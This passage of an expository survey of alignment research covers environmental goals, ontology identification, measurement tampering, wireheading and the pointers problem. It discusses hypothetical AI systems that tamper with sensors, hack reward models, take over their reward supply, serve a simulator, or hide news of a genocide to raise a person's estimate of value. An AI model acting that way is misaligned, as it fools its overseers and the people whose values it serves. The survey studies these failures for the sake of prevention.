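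Later links in the causal chain predict the labels better than the strawberry does. Suppose there are 1000 labelled examples. In four of them a plastic strawberry deceived the second person, and in one she slipped on a banana peel and labelled a scarf as a strawberry. "There is a strawberry on the pedestal" predicts 995 labels correctly. "She believes there is a strawberry" predicts 999, since it also accounts for the plastic ones. "Something presses the button" predicts all 1000. Later concepts are more accurate because they reflect everything that happened earlier in the chain, including errors that earlier concepts miss. A system that seeks only predictive accuracy will therefore settle on the button if it understands the chain well enough. A less capable system may settle on the strawberry because it doesn't yet understand the person, and change its concept when it does.

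Letting the system run its own experiments makes this worse. It can test whether the label depends on her belief or on the button by pressing the button when she doesn't believe there is a strawberry. The label comes out positive, which is evidence that it depends on the button. The designers need something other than accuracy to select the right link.

Varied examples can rule out some links. If the teacher uses several cameras and lamps, and strawberries from gardens as well as farms, no hypothesis about a particular camera, lamp or farm will fit. But the hypothesis "whatever gets a positive label" still fits, much as it did with Demski's bridges.

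A system could also keep all the hypotheses that fit the data, classify a case only when they all agree, and otherwise ask a human. Taylor and colleagues describe a method of this kind called KWIK, for "knows what it knows". Efficient versions exist only for simple classes of hypotheses, and the guarantees require one of the hypotheses to be correct. The system would also have to describe the plastic strawberry before building it and ask whether that is what the teacher meant. If it built the strawberry and waited for the button, it would again be running an experiment that favours the button.

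Enough interventions can establish the order of the causal chain. Blocking the light changes the image but not the strawberry, whereas removing the strawberry changes both. But even a complete and correct causal diagram doesn't show which variable the teacher meant. A designer who could read the diagram might mark that variable by hand, which is the hope behind transparent priors.

Otherwise the designer needs a rule such as the one Arbital suggests, in which the algorithm looks for a simple, direct relation between the object on the pedestal and the label, without using its model of the person or of the forces on the button. This rule deliberately accepts 995 correct labels instead of 1000. The system might still use the forbidden information indirectly, by describing the object with properties so complicated that together they amount to "looks like a strawberry to her". That would improve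 its predictions without formally mentioning her. Arbital's possible defences include capping the concept's complexity once the system has learned it well enough, and requiring the algorithm to store everything it infers about her in one place. These defences look most promising when the intended concept is simple. If the intended concept is as complicated as a person's opinion, a cap on complexity might not separate it from the unwanted one.

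### Several sensors and their common cause

If several sensors respond to one object, their responses have a common cause, and each sensor's own wiring is not part of it. Christiano's *Finding gliders in the game of life*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which he founded, develops this idea. The game of life is a grid of cells that switch on and off according to simple rules, and a glider is a pattern of five cells that are on, which moves diagonally across the grid. In the paper's example, scientists see only two sensors, A and B, which lie 25 cells apart on a diagonal. Each fires on 0.1 per cent of time steps. If they were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of time steps, but the scientists observe this on 0.01 per cent. They suspect that some object travels from A to B, and train a model that reproduces the correlation. The part of the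 model that accounts for most of the correlation should represent the glider.

Earlier events are common causes too. A "glider gun", a pattern that keeps emitting gliders, would also cause both sensors to fire, so Christiano proposes looking for the latest common cause. For a strawberry, the correlation is between its shape, red colour, green stem, seeds and flavour. A new object counts as a strawberry only if every argument that explains 99.9999 per cent of that correlation in the training data also explains the observations of the new object. A laboratory imitation fails because one can explain nearly all of the correlation without mentioning imitations. A strawberry that a robot picks from a field should pass.

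An exact atomic copy of a strawberry also fails, because its properties occur together for an unusual reason. Christiano at first thought this was a mistake but later came to think it was right. He compares it to a request to be moved somewhere, which a system should not fulfil by killing the person and building a copy at the destination. But the same strictness could make a system reject a good result because it was achieved in a new way, and finding new ways of doing things is much of the reason for building a capable system. Christiano acknowledges that the method might detect only anomalies. It also isn't clear what a correlation means in a single example, and he is not sure that the proposal will work.

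*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment that resembles the identification half of the toy problem. In one of its four datasets, short computer programs put a diamond in a vault, and then a protector and a robber act on it. Three measurements check the vault's shine, its hardness and its printed description. The training data contain 5000 trusted programs, in which the measurements always match the truth, and 20,000 untrusted ones, in which a rock might replace the diamond or altered code might print "Diamond" regardless. In a tenth of the untrusted programs, all three measurements are positive even though the diamond is gone. The researchers train a language model to predict the measurements, then try to extract from it whether the diamond is really there, without using true labels for the untrusted programs.

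One of their techniques trains a simple classifier on the model's internal activations to recognize cases in which several sensors give contradictory measurements, on the assumption that failed tampering resembles successful tampering. This technique performed best, though far from perfectly, on a dataset of stories about an AI system that may deceive its auditors. On the diamond dataset, four techniques beat simple baselines, but the paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about whether they came close to a classifier trained on the true labels. No technique helped much on a fourth dataset, in which incorrect programs pass their tests. The results suggest that a model trained to predict sensor readings can contain usable information about what causes them. They don't show that an agent would pursue goals defined by those causes, because Roger and colleagues wrote or generated the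 deceptive cases themselves and no agent searched for new ones.

### The easy and hard problems of wireheading

In *Stable Pointers to Value II*, Demski compares ways of teaching an environmental goal with ways of teaching values in general. A standard reinforcement learner has an incentive to take over whatever supplies its reward, which he calls the easy problem of wireheading. An observation-utility agent avoids this problem by judging future plans with its current utility function, so it gains nothing by changing that function's later output. But if the agent is uncertain which utility function is right and tries to learn what a human wants, someone has to define how much the human likes a plan. The agent can usually manipulate whatever that definition refers to, which Demski calls the hard problem of wireheading.

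Approval-directed agents are a response to the hard problem. They choose each action based on how much a human would approve of it, and do not plan ahead to maximize total approval. Designers have to trust a learned model of human judgement, and it isn't obvious how such an agent could compete with systems that do plan ahead.

Demski pairs these three designs with three ways of teaching a system to build bridges, while calling the analogy messy. A classifier on camera images corresponds to the reinforcement learner, because both require designers to keep adding penalties for tricks they had not foreseen. A classifier on the world-model corresponds to the observation-utility agent. Asking humans to judge invented cases corresponds to the approval-directed agent, because both demand more work from people.

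*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) gives a small example of the need for repeated patches. The researchers trained language models on counselling and creative writing, using a reward model that learns from human preferences to score answers. Retraining the reward model on the hacks they had discovered did not prevent hacking, although the new version was about as accurate as the old one on its test set. Penalties updated during training worked better, but they could only address hacks that had already appeared in the language models' answers. This fits Demski's claim that nobody can list all the necessary negative examples in advance. The experiment doesn't test a classifier on the world-model, which was supposed to make the list unnecessary.

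### A simulator as the most probable cause

A goal about the causes of sensory data depends on what the system believes those causes are. Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* describes a problem it credits to Christiano, who replied that others had seen it before him. Suppose a system's goal is to do what its programmers want, and it identifies them as the cause of certain keystrokes. A distant superintelligence runs a million simulated copies of this system, all with the same percepts as the original. If the system gives equal weight to being each of them, it concludes that the odds are a million to one that it is in a simulation. It then identifies its "programmers" as whatever the superintelligence made the cause of the keystrokes, and the superintelligence can give them any wishes it likes. By the same reasoning, a system would conclude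 that the cause of a strawberry image is most likely a piece of computer memory.

The system's belief in the simulations is enough to cause the problem, even if they don't exist. According to Arbital, the problem arises by default under three conditions. The system must reason about the causes of its percepts as part of the world. It must also expect distant superintelligences to care about what happens here and to choose their actions partly to influence systems that model them. Finally, beliefs about the environment must be able to redirect its goal. An agent with a purely sensory goal doesn't meet the last condition in the same way, so defining goals by causes introduces this weakness while removing another.

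Christiano did not consider this a priority. He thought that if the system made only a few errors based on such beliefs, people could correct them and limit the damage, though even that would be a demanding requirement. If the system assigns a 99.999 per cent probability to being in a simulation and makes tens of thousands of errors, he would call this a failure of learning, because it should generalise from its mistakes after wrongly predicting for the hundredth time that it is in a simulation. He also regarded giving equal weight to every copy as a critical learning failure in itself.

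A reply on the same page points out that a superintelligence might really run the copies. The belief would then not be an error, and a process that removes only false beliefs would not help. Christiano's answer has a related gap. The system can learn from failed predictions to dismiss simulations that should already have looked different from reality, but if a simulator reproduces the real percepts exactly until one critical moment, there are no earlier failures to learn from.

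Researchers also disagree about whether this should count as an attack. *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* discusses the version for the universal distribution, the weighting of programs by length that AIXI uses. Its author had believed that if such a reasoner takes the possibility of a simulation seriously, people should too, so this was not an attack. The author later moved some way towards Christiano's view. The objection does little to help the designer of a system with a simple task, since even a well-founded belief could lead the real system to serve a simulator instead of providing the strawberry that the person at the webcam wants.

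## Ontological crises and ontology identification

A system's picture of what the world consists of can change when it comes to believe it is in a simulation, or through an ordinary scientific discovery. For example, de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a certain temperature. Its designers defined this goal in terms of the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts a quantum model, that model may not refer to atoms, and the agent can no longer use the goal to determine which states to prefer.

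An ontology here is the set of kinds of objects, states and properties that a world-model uses. The agent in the example is in an ontological crisis because its goal is defined in an ontology it has replaced, and it can't evaluate its plans until it reinterprets the goal. Ontology identification is a wider problem. It arises even if the representation never changes, because designers may not know how a learned model represents atoms. An agent can also fail at ontology identification without a crisis, by fitting every new observation into its old ontology.

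De Blanc notes that a goal about percepts avoids an ontological crisis, since the set of possible percepts stays the same when the agent's theory changes. He rejects this solution because an agent with such a goal may try to manipulate its percepts.

### A map from the new model to the old

De Blanc wants a programmer to write a utility function for one model that she understands, and then to have a general procedure translate it into other models. He works this out for finite state models, which have a finite number of states, all hidden from the agent. At each step the agent takes an action, and the model moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the action and the previous state. The model then produces a sensor reading that depends only on the new state.

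The model is completely described by a transition matrix $T^x$ for each action $x$ and a single sensor matrix $A$. Column $j$ of $T^x$ gives the probability of each possible next state when the current state is $j$, and column $j$ of $A$ gives the probability of each sensor reading in state $j$.

Let $O_0$ be the old model, with the utility function $U$, and $O_1$ the new one. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from the states of $O_1$ to the states of $O_0$ (it has nothing to do with the map that Taylor and colleagues proposed). The map runs from new to old so that the agent can take a state of its new model, find the old state that it corresponds to, and use the utility of that old state. De Blanc writes the resulting utility function as $U \circ \phi$. Since $\phi$ may spread a new state over several old ones, the utility of a new state $j$ is an average:

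$$(U \circ \phi)(j) = \sum_i \phi_{ij}\,U(i),$$

where $\phi_{ij}$ is the probability that $\phi$ assigns to the old state $i$.

The map $\phi$ should depend only on the structure of the two models, so that renaming the states makes no difference. If the models have the same structure, $\phi$ should match each state with its counterpart, and if their structures are nearly the same, $\phi$ should come close to such a matching. De Blanc expects some similarity because both models describe the same reality.

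To find such a map, de Blanc introduces another one, $\phi^{-1}$, which runs from the old states to the new and need not be a true inverse. He then borrows an idea from computer science called bisimulation, which here means that each model can stand in for the other. To predict the result of action $x$ in the new model, the agent can translate its current state into the old model, predict the result there, and translate it back. The matrix for these three steps is $\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi$, and it should come close to $T_1^x$. The sensor readings should also agree, so $A_0\phi$ should come close to $A_1$. He requires the same in the opposite direction.

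He measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares a true distribution $p$ with an approximation $q$:

$$D(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as $q$ gives less probability to what really happens. It becomes infinite if $q$ rules out something that $p$ allows. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The best maps are those that minimize

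$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}).$$

De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in both sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes incompatible. The version here follows his prose description.

### The corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and if it tries to move past an end, it stays where it is. Its sensors report whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so the four places have utilities of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five places.

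Intuitively, the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows that one could also argue, with some strain, for standing one step short of it, since the corridor is longer than the agent expected. He searched for the best maps with a simple hill-climbing program, which starts from random values and keeps making improvements until it finds no more. The best result of ten runs had these entries, with every other entry equal to zero:

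$$\phi_{11} = \phi_{22} = \phi_{34} = \phi_{45} = 1, \qquad \phi_{23} = 0.503, \qquad \phi_{33} = 0.496.$$

The first index in each pair is a place in the old corridor, and the second is a place in the new one. The map matches the ends of the new corridor to the ends of the old one, and the places next to the ends to their old counterparts. The new middle place is two steps from either end. In the old corridor, place 2 is two steps from the right end and place 3 is two steps from the left end. Both fit equally well, so the map divides the new middle place between them.

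The table gives the resulting utilities. Its last column applies the same map to a goal that de Blanc does not consider, in which the old places have utilities of 0, 1, 2 and 3.

| New place | Matching old place | Utility if only the right end counts | Utility if further right is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 3 |

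For de Blanc's goal, the result matches intuition. For the graded goal, the order is right, but the outer steps are worth twice as much as the inner ones, although nothing about the new corridor makes them more valuable. This could matter if the agent has to choose between gambles over where it ends up.

The two models also match less closely than the clean result suggests. If the agent predicts a step to the right from the middle by going through the old model, the published matrices give the correct place a probability of only 36 per cent and the right end 50 per cent. De Blanc observes that translating a state to the other model and back nearly recovers the original information. This is roughly true of the places in the old model, each of which comes back as itself at least 85 per cent of the time, but the middle place in the new model does so only 28 per cent of the time.

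### What the corridor leaves untested

The corridor is also an easy test because the right end has its own sensor reading in both models, so an agent with the sensory goal of seeing the right end would make the same choices. The method would be more useful for a goal whose achievement can't be determined from sensor readings, but it may have no unique answer for such a goal.

Suppose a sealed box contains a coin. The agent can turn the coin over or leave it, and no sensor reveals which side is up. The agent's goal is for the coin to be heads up. Even if the new model has exactly the same structure as the old one, the map between them can match heads with heads or heads with tails. Both maps bring de Blanc's total to zero, but the second reverses the goal. This example isn't in his paper, but it follows from his requirement that the names of states make no difference. The same difficulty could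 arise with an apricot and a fake that responds to every action in the same way.

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, defines it only for one class of models, and says it is computationally intractable for large ones. His program found several local optima even for the corridor, so a single run can end with a worse map. He leaves open what to do when the models are continuous or divide time into steps of different lengths, or when the agent's sensors or motors change. He also suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their picture of the world changes.

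The two replies in a 2011 LessWrong thread, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, raise more basic doubts. One commenter agreed that the problem is important, but thought that choosing and upgrading an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems that a search for specific algorithms is "doomed or at least highly premature". The other liked the idea of looking for structural matches but found much of the method unmotivated, including the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is not symmetrical, and wondered whether it might make an agent behave erratically as it changes ontologies.

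Each divergence treats one distribution as the truth, but the total includes terms in both directions, so exchanging the two models does not change it. This partly answers the complaint about symmetry. The measure also suits this task because it heavily penalizes a map that rules out something the agent may encounter. The philosophical doubt is harder to answer. A good structural match is some evidence that two states are the same thing under different descriptions, but de Blanc gives no argument that such a match is always the one the designers would want.

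### The diamond maximizer

In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, Yudkowsky examines a version of the problem without de Blanc's small models. The task is to describe a program that turns as much of the physical universe into diamond as possible. Yudkowsky removes several other difficulties by assuming that the program has unlimited computing power, runs on a processor outside the world, and meets no other agents like itself. Diamond also seems to have a precise definition, as carbon atoms covalently bound to four other carbon atoms, so the designers don't have to convey anything as complicated as human values.

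Yudkowsky identifies two remaining obstacles. The first is unknown substrate, which means the designers may not know what diamonds ultimately consist of. They can define a carbon atom as one whose nucleus has six protons, and a proton in terms of quarks, but there may be something more fundamental than quarks that nobody has discovered. The second is unknown representation, which means that even designers who know exactly what a diamond is may not know how to find one in the agent's model.

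A designer can't just give AIXI the goal of making diamonds, because AIXI's hypotheses are arbitrary programs and the designer doesn't know how they represent diamonds. Arbital gives an extreme example, in which a program might predict AIXI's percepts by simulating a universe where a superintelligent civilization evolves, then inducing that civilization to make the predictions. To count diamonds, a utility function would have to decode the simulated universe, find the superintelligence, decode its thoughts, and find a concept like "diamond" among them. Even then, the count would be available only if the superintelligence had already worked out how much diamond there is in the world outside the simulation.

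Soares uses the same goal to show that the difficulty also affects anyone judging an agent from outside. Suppose a judge wants to score an agent by the amount of diamond in its environment, added up over time, instead of by its rewards. The judge has a program that represents the environment and a record of the agent's actions and observations, and must work out from these how much diamond there was. Soares calls this the final step in specifying the problem that an agent in the real world faces.

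Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds has some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, much as a model made of atoms has something that corresponds to water. But the correspondence may be convoluted and have many edge cases. He also warns against building present-day physics into the set of possible worlds, because reality once looked Newtonian and current theories may also turn out to be wrong.

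### An agent that believes only in atoms

One way to make the representation known is to fix it in advance. Yudkowsky's AIXI-atomic does this by considering only universes of classical atoms, as physicists might have described them in about 1900. In its model, carbon atoms have a known code, and each atom has a list of the atoms it is bound to. The utility function counts carbon atoms bound to exactly four others. AIXI-atomic also has a fixed rule for converting the simulated light that reaches its webcam into predicted data, so it knows how its percepts fit into each universe. It updates its beliefs like AIXI and chooses the actions it expects to produce the most diamond.

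This might work in a universe of classical atoms, but in the actual universe the agent will eventually see the results of quantum experiments. A human physicist would conclude that carbon atoms have an internal structure, but AIXI-atomic has no such hypothesis. Its simplest remaining explanation is that an enormous computer, itself made of classical atoms, simulates quantum physics and controls what the webcam shows.

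AIXI-atomic then tries to maximize diamond in the classical universe that contains this computer. It has little reason to care about diamonds in the laboratory, since it regards them as data in a simulation. Arbital says only that it isn't obvious how such an agent would behave. This resembles the case in which a distant superintelligence simulates the system, but here no simulator has to exist. The agent believes the laboratory is simulated because its designers left out the true explanation.

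AIXI-atomic never has an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense, since it never replaces its ontology and its goal remains well defined in every universe it considers. It still fails at ontology identification, because "carbon" in its model no longer corresponds to carbon in the world.

Arbital describes this as caring only about diamonds made of fundamental carbon. To see why, compare two actions $a$ and $b$ by the difference in their expected utility,

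$$\sum_w P(w)\,[U(w,a) - U(w,b)],$$

where $w$ ranges over possible universes. A universe made of quarks drops out of the sum if the agent gives it a probability of zero. It also drops out if the agent considers it possible but gives every outcome in it the same utility. The agent's choices are the same in both cases, so its behaviour can't reveal whether it disbelieves in quarks or is indifferent to anything made of them.

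### Rebinding the goal

The designers wanted an agent that learns nuclear physics and decides that the carbon atoms in its utility function are nuclei with six protons. Arbital calls making this adjustment the utility rebinding problem and says that there are no candidate formulas for it, which is slightly too strong because de Blanc's $U \circ \phi$ is a candidate for small models in a shared format. But de Blanc's formula offers no practical way to compare a theory of atoms with a theory of quantum fields.

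A rebinding formula would also have to handle cases that the old concept doesn't settle. Carbon-14 forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that knows nothing of neutrons can't ask whether diamonds made of carbon-14 count. After it learns nuclear physics, it has to decide whether they are valuable, and the old definition doesn't contain an answer. Carbon-14 is as good as any other carbon if the designers wanted the chemical properties of diamond, but it may not be if they cared about mass.

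Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Someone who thinks of minds as indivisible can treat every creature as either a person or not one. Once she learns that minds have parts, she has to decide how much she cares about a creature that has some of them, such as empathy and the ability to plan, but lacks recursive language. She could know every relevant fact about the chimpanzee's brain and still not know the answer. If even a definition of diamond raises questions like this, a definition of human welfare will raise many more.

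It may be possible to separate the technical part from the question of value. A formula might first bind "carbon" to the most common isotope, carbon-12, then flag carbon-14 as an uncertain case for the agent to ask its programmers about. But the agent has to know who its programmers are. If it defines them as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, it may be unable to identify them.

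In *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a philosophy thesis at the University of Tartu, Pärnpuu argues that researchers have grouped several different problems under one name. Some involve granularity, as when a subatomic theory replaces an atomic one and describes the same environment in more detail. These can be easy or very hard to solve, depending on how the theories relate. Others involve context. A pointing finger may be harmless in one culture and insulting in another, and describing the finger in more detail will not reveal the difference.

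Pärnpuu also considers goals that turn out to have no object, such as finding someone's sister when that person has no sister. De Blanc's method can't identify such goals, because $\phi$ has to match every new state with an old state or a mixture of old states. The method would instead translate the goal into whatever most resembled finding a sister. A better procedure would sometimes have to return no translation.

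### Multi-level maps and transparent priors

A real agent would probably meet this problem long before it discovered new physics, such as what lies beneath quarks. Because modelling an aeroplane atom by atom is impractical, the agent would describe it in terms of wings for aerodynamics and atoms for chemistry, and would also model how the two descriptions are connected in principle. Arbital calls this a multi-level map. The agent might then find a more efficient way to represent diamonds, and its goal would have to still apply after that change too.

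When Yudkowsky wrote, nobody had proposed a formal account of how to reason about probability with such maps, even with unlimited computing power. He thought a two-level account would be major progress. In his notes, he tentatively suggests half adders, small circuits that add two binary digits, as a test case. The upper level could describe a circuit as something that adds, and the lower level could describe its logic gates. The agent should be able to use the upper level while filling in only part of the lower one, and it should update its beliefs about both in response to evidence.

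Yudkowsky's other main suggestion is a transparent prior, which limits the agent's hypotheses to a language that designers can read. The language should be general enough to account for any computable sequence of percepts, but it should not count every program as an explanation. A simple example is a dynamic Bayesian network, which shows how variables influence one another over time. Designers can search such a network for the cause of an image of a diamond, which they can't do with an arbitrary program. In a richer language with objects and categories, the best hypothesis might already have a category for diamond, such as category number 803,844.

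A separate program would then have to find that category. It could search for a description, such as objects that have six parts of each of three kinds and join to four similar objects in a tetrahedral structure. The designers could repeat the search after each change in the agent's model. The program could also look for the causes of pictures of diamonds, or the programmers could inspect the model themselves, though they might have to do so after every change. Arbital adds that the agent must have no incentive to influence the search. Otherwise the agent, like the delivery drone that writes its own calendar entry, might arrange the world so that the program identifies something easier to make.

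Being able to read a system's hypotheses does not guarantee that the right one is among them or that the system will favor it. AIXI-atomic has a completely transparent prior, since its designers can read every atom in every universe it considers, but it still fails because the simplest explanation available is a computer that simulates something else. Arbital acknowledges that a dynamic Bayesian network could fail in the same way. Designers need a hypothesis language in which the best explanation of diamond pictures refers directly to diamonds, and choosing one requires some knowledge of what the world is like. Large neural networks have nothing as convenient as a numbered list of categories, and researchers working on natural latents and on eliciting latent knowledge have since studied whether they can still find human concepts in these networks.

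### Whether the difficulty comes from hand-coding

Christiano, in comments on the Arbital article, questioned whether the problem would arise for any sensible design. AIXI-atomic goes wrong because someone wrote "carbon" into its ontology by hand. An agent that learns what a word refers to starts with perceptions and an unknown world, and has to work out how the word relates to that world. Whatever mechanism taught it the meaning of "programmer" can teach it the meaning again under a new physical theory.

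He thought it more likely that no separate step would be necessary. The agent's beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would adjust automatically along with its beliefs about physics, and would help to shape those beliefs. Suppose an agent has learned to recognize diamonds by their hardness, their appearance and the way people talk about them. When it discovers nuclear physics, it still has this evidence. Any theory it adopts has to account for these stones, so the new theory is already connected to them. People kept track of water in much the same way when they learned that it is made of molecules.

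Six months and several discussions later, Christiano still considered this a serious concern, and reported that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had independently responded in the same way. He suspected the problem was an artefact of the diamond example, because diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and specify what counts as diamond in it. Everyone agreed that this strategy would not work for real goals, and Christiano thought it almost as clear that it would not work for diamonds. He said that everyone he had talked to at MIRI gave a subtler justification when pressed, but he knew of no public account of it. He accepted that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but found this a strange way to describe or attack it.

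The article contains some material for a reply. It agrees that nobody can write a utility function by hand, and uses AIXI-atomic's failure partly to show this. Its passage about an agent that can't find its programmers shows the same difficulty in designs that rely on human answers, but Christiano's argument applies there too, since the agent could relearn who its programmers are. Multi-level maps provide a stronger reply because they don't depend on exotic physics. If a system's representation changes often, relearning has to work every time, and an unnoticed error could affect everything the system does afterwards.

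Relearning what "diamond" refers to preserves a system's goal only if the same evidence leads to the same object again. In the strawberry example, a system may switch its concept from the strawberry to the button once it understands people better. Christiano's mechanism would then make an update that the designers did not want, and the system would have no reason to regard it as a mistake. The old evidence also would not determine whether carbon-14 counts if no one had ever labelled an example of it.

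Christiano's objection therefore seems right about ontological crises. If an agent has learned its concepts from evidence, a change of theory need not make its goal meaningless, and a special formula for translating utilities may be unnecessary. The identification problem remains, since the designers still need a learning procedure that picks out diamonds and keeps doing so as the model improves. But the objection does remove much of the reason to study that problem through agents with hand-written ontologies.

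Yudkowsky considered this one of the problems more likely to be averted in practice. He wrote that designers may be able to handle it for systems that carry out human orders, if programmers can read the changes to the system's representation quickly enough or if most changes leave certain levels intact. Pärnpuu also wrote in 2016 that programmers could still avoid the problem by intervening manually.

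### Goals about what the universe computes

Later formal work mostly tries to avoid the need for translation. Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, studies an agent that doesn't perceive its reward directly but can estimate it at any moment by some experiment, which may mean giving up some reward. The reward function no longer takes the agent's observations as its input, which Kosoy says avoids de Blanc's problem. However, the agent can't learn to do well unless the reward function satisfies certain assumptions.

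Kosoy and Appel proposed a more ambitious theory in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021). Their agent considers many hypotheses about physics, and each may have its own ontology, so a utility function over physical states would need a different domain for each hypothesis. They reject requiring every hypothesis to come with a map to a single ontology of values, much like de Blanc's $\phi$. Such a map makes it too easy to construct odd hypotheses, for example that a physical constant doubles if all the paperclips are red. It also leaves the agent open to manipulation by a distant simulator, because the map in a hypothesis can make the simulator's world look like the one that matters.

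They define value in terms of computations instead. Suppose the designers have a theory of physics, not necessarily the final one, in which "diamond" has a clear meaning. They can write a program that calculates how a world develops under this theory from given initial conditions and counts the diamond in it. On this view, a history full of diamond is real if the actual universe carries out the corresponding computation, whatever it is made of at the lowest level.

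The agent then has to know which computations the universe carries out. Kosoy and Appel introduce the bridge transform, which takes a hypothesis about programs and physics and returns the facts about programs that are present in the physical world. The basic idea is that if a program is running, its output should affect what happens.

For example, suppose a program can output 0 or 1, and a lamp is red with probability 0.9 if the output is 0 and 0.3 if it is 1. The two distributions overlap by 0.4, which is the part of the lamp's behaviour that could be the same whatever the output is. Kosoy and Appel prove that the probability that the program is not running is at most this overlap. If the output made no difference to the lamp, the overlap would be 1, and the lamp would provide no evidence that the program runs. The theory uses infra-Bayesianism, which represents uncertainty with sets of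 distributions, because a single distribution can't express the uncertainty the agent must have about the program's output.

Two of their results give guarantees about ontological crises, and De Blanc had nothing comparable. First, when a hypothesis moves to a more detailed ontology, such as from everyday objects to atoms, the description of which computations are running can become more informative but not less. Second, if the fine details depend on the outputs of programs only through the coarser state, the move doesn't change which computations are running. A goal about computations therefore keeps its meaning when the ontology changes, and under the second result's condition, the new details don't alter how well the agent thinks the goal is satisfied.

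These proofs are about the bridge transform for finite sets. Kosoy and Appel did not prove that an agent could learn which hypothesis is true while making few serious mistakes. They only sketched the diamond maximizer and did not know how to handle a theory of physics that involves chance. It is also unclear what happens if the designers' theory is wrong. The framework can leave parts of a theory open, which suits an incomplete theory, but classical physics makes definite predictions that are false. The universe may not carry out that theory's computations exactly, and the designers would have to know which parts of the theory to leave open.

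The theory also restricts which goals an agent can have. The bridge transform can establish that a computation is running but never that it isn't, since a closer look at the world might always reveal it. An agent therefore can't treat an additional computation as making things worse, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. This is not a problem for a diamond maximizer, which never objects to more diamond. But people can imagine worlds they consider worse than nothing, while an agent of this kind would always rank the destruction of everything that matters as the worst outcome. Kosoy and Appel suggest that the principle might cause little harm in practice, because an agent that can only choose between such outcomes has probably gone badly wrong already. In a later review of the work, Kosoy still regarded the principle as the strongest objection.

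The definition of value seems to create another difficulty for environmental goals, which Kosoy and Appel do not discuss for diamonds. A computer that simulates a world full of diamond also carries out the computation that makes such a history real. The utility function depends on the best history that the universe computes, so the agent could satisfy it by building the computer and leaving the world's actual carbon alone. This could be easier than making diamonds if an exact simulation needs little computation, which may be the case for a regular crystal under a simple classical theory. Someone who thinks a simulated person matters as much as any other may accept this outcome, but the designers of a diamond maximizer wanted physical diamonds.

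## Finding human concepts inside a learned world-model

Kosoy and Appel's approach requires designers to write a program that recognizes diamond, which is feasible because diamond has a short physical description. Nobody can write such a program for happiness or safety. Designers might instead use a concept that the system has already learned. A neural network that predicts its percepts well probably represents much of what causes them, but it stores this information in a huge collection of unlabelled numbers, and the designers have to find the part that corresponds to a human concept. De Blanc's method compared two models that the agent could inspect in full. Here one model is in a person's head and the other is in a machine, and nobody can simply read either.

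### Values that depend on unseen things

In *The Pointers Problem*, John Wentworth (2020) imagines an AI that tries to learn what a person values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. In one world, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. Unless the AI already treats this as important, the pictures probably won't show it, and she will rank that world as highly as a similar one without the genocide. She ranks other worlds low because she sees mass graves in their pictures, most likely in news broadcasts. The AI may conclude that she wants mass killings to stay out of the news.

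For example, suppose a world with the genocide has a utility of −100 for her and a world without it 0. If the news shows mass graves, she thinks a genocide is 90 per cent likely, and if it doesn't, 1 per cent. Her estimate of the utility is −90 with the news report and −1 without it. If the genocide is happening, a system that maximizes her estimate can raise it by 89 by suppressing the report, although the actual utility stays at −100. The system maximizes $E[u(Z) \mid D]$, but she wants $u(Z)$ itself to be high, where $D$ is what she sees, $Z$ is the state of the world and $u$ is her utility function.

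$Z$ is also hard to define. Wentworth treats the person as an ideal agent that maximizes expected utility and has a causal diagram as its world-model. Most variables in the diagram are latent, since people infer trees, cars and other people from what reaches their senses. The person works out only the parts of the diagram she needs for a decision, so her utility can depend on people she will never think about. If her choices don't affect those people, her behaviour can't reveal how much she values their happiness.

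Her values are therefore a function of variables in her own model, but she wants those values satisfied in reality. Wentworth's pointers problem is the question of what these variables correspond to in the world, or in another agent's model. Some may correspond to nothing. If she values the happiness of ghosts, a system can't make ghosts happy, and convincing her that they are happy isn't what she wanted. A system that plans with her model will make her mistakes, but a better model may not contain the variables that her values refer to.

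Asking her to rank the system's actions instead of pictures doesn't avoid this problem. She can't work out all the consequences of an action, and her model may predict some of them wrongly. Her model may also lack any concept of the action, as a premodern thinker's world-model would have lacked any concept of genetic engineering.

Wentworth does not think the problem is hopeless. The concept of a tree refers to a pattern that occurs in many places, so people can learn about other trees by examining one. An alien with a very different world-model could notice the same pattern because the pattern is useful for prediction.

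### Depression and the ghosts of ancestors

*The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations* (Demski, 2021) separates five difficulties in this problem. People can't evaluate options well enough for a system to just optimize their evaluations. Designers can give a system only a little information about human values, and it has to learn the rest from that. Human behaviour fits many different sets of values. Even a system that knew people's values exactly might not be able to apply them in its own ontology, which Demski takes to be Wentworth's main subject. The fifth difficulty is the hard problem of wireheading, the incentive to manipulate the people whose values a system is learning.

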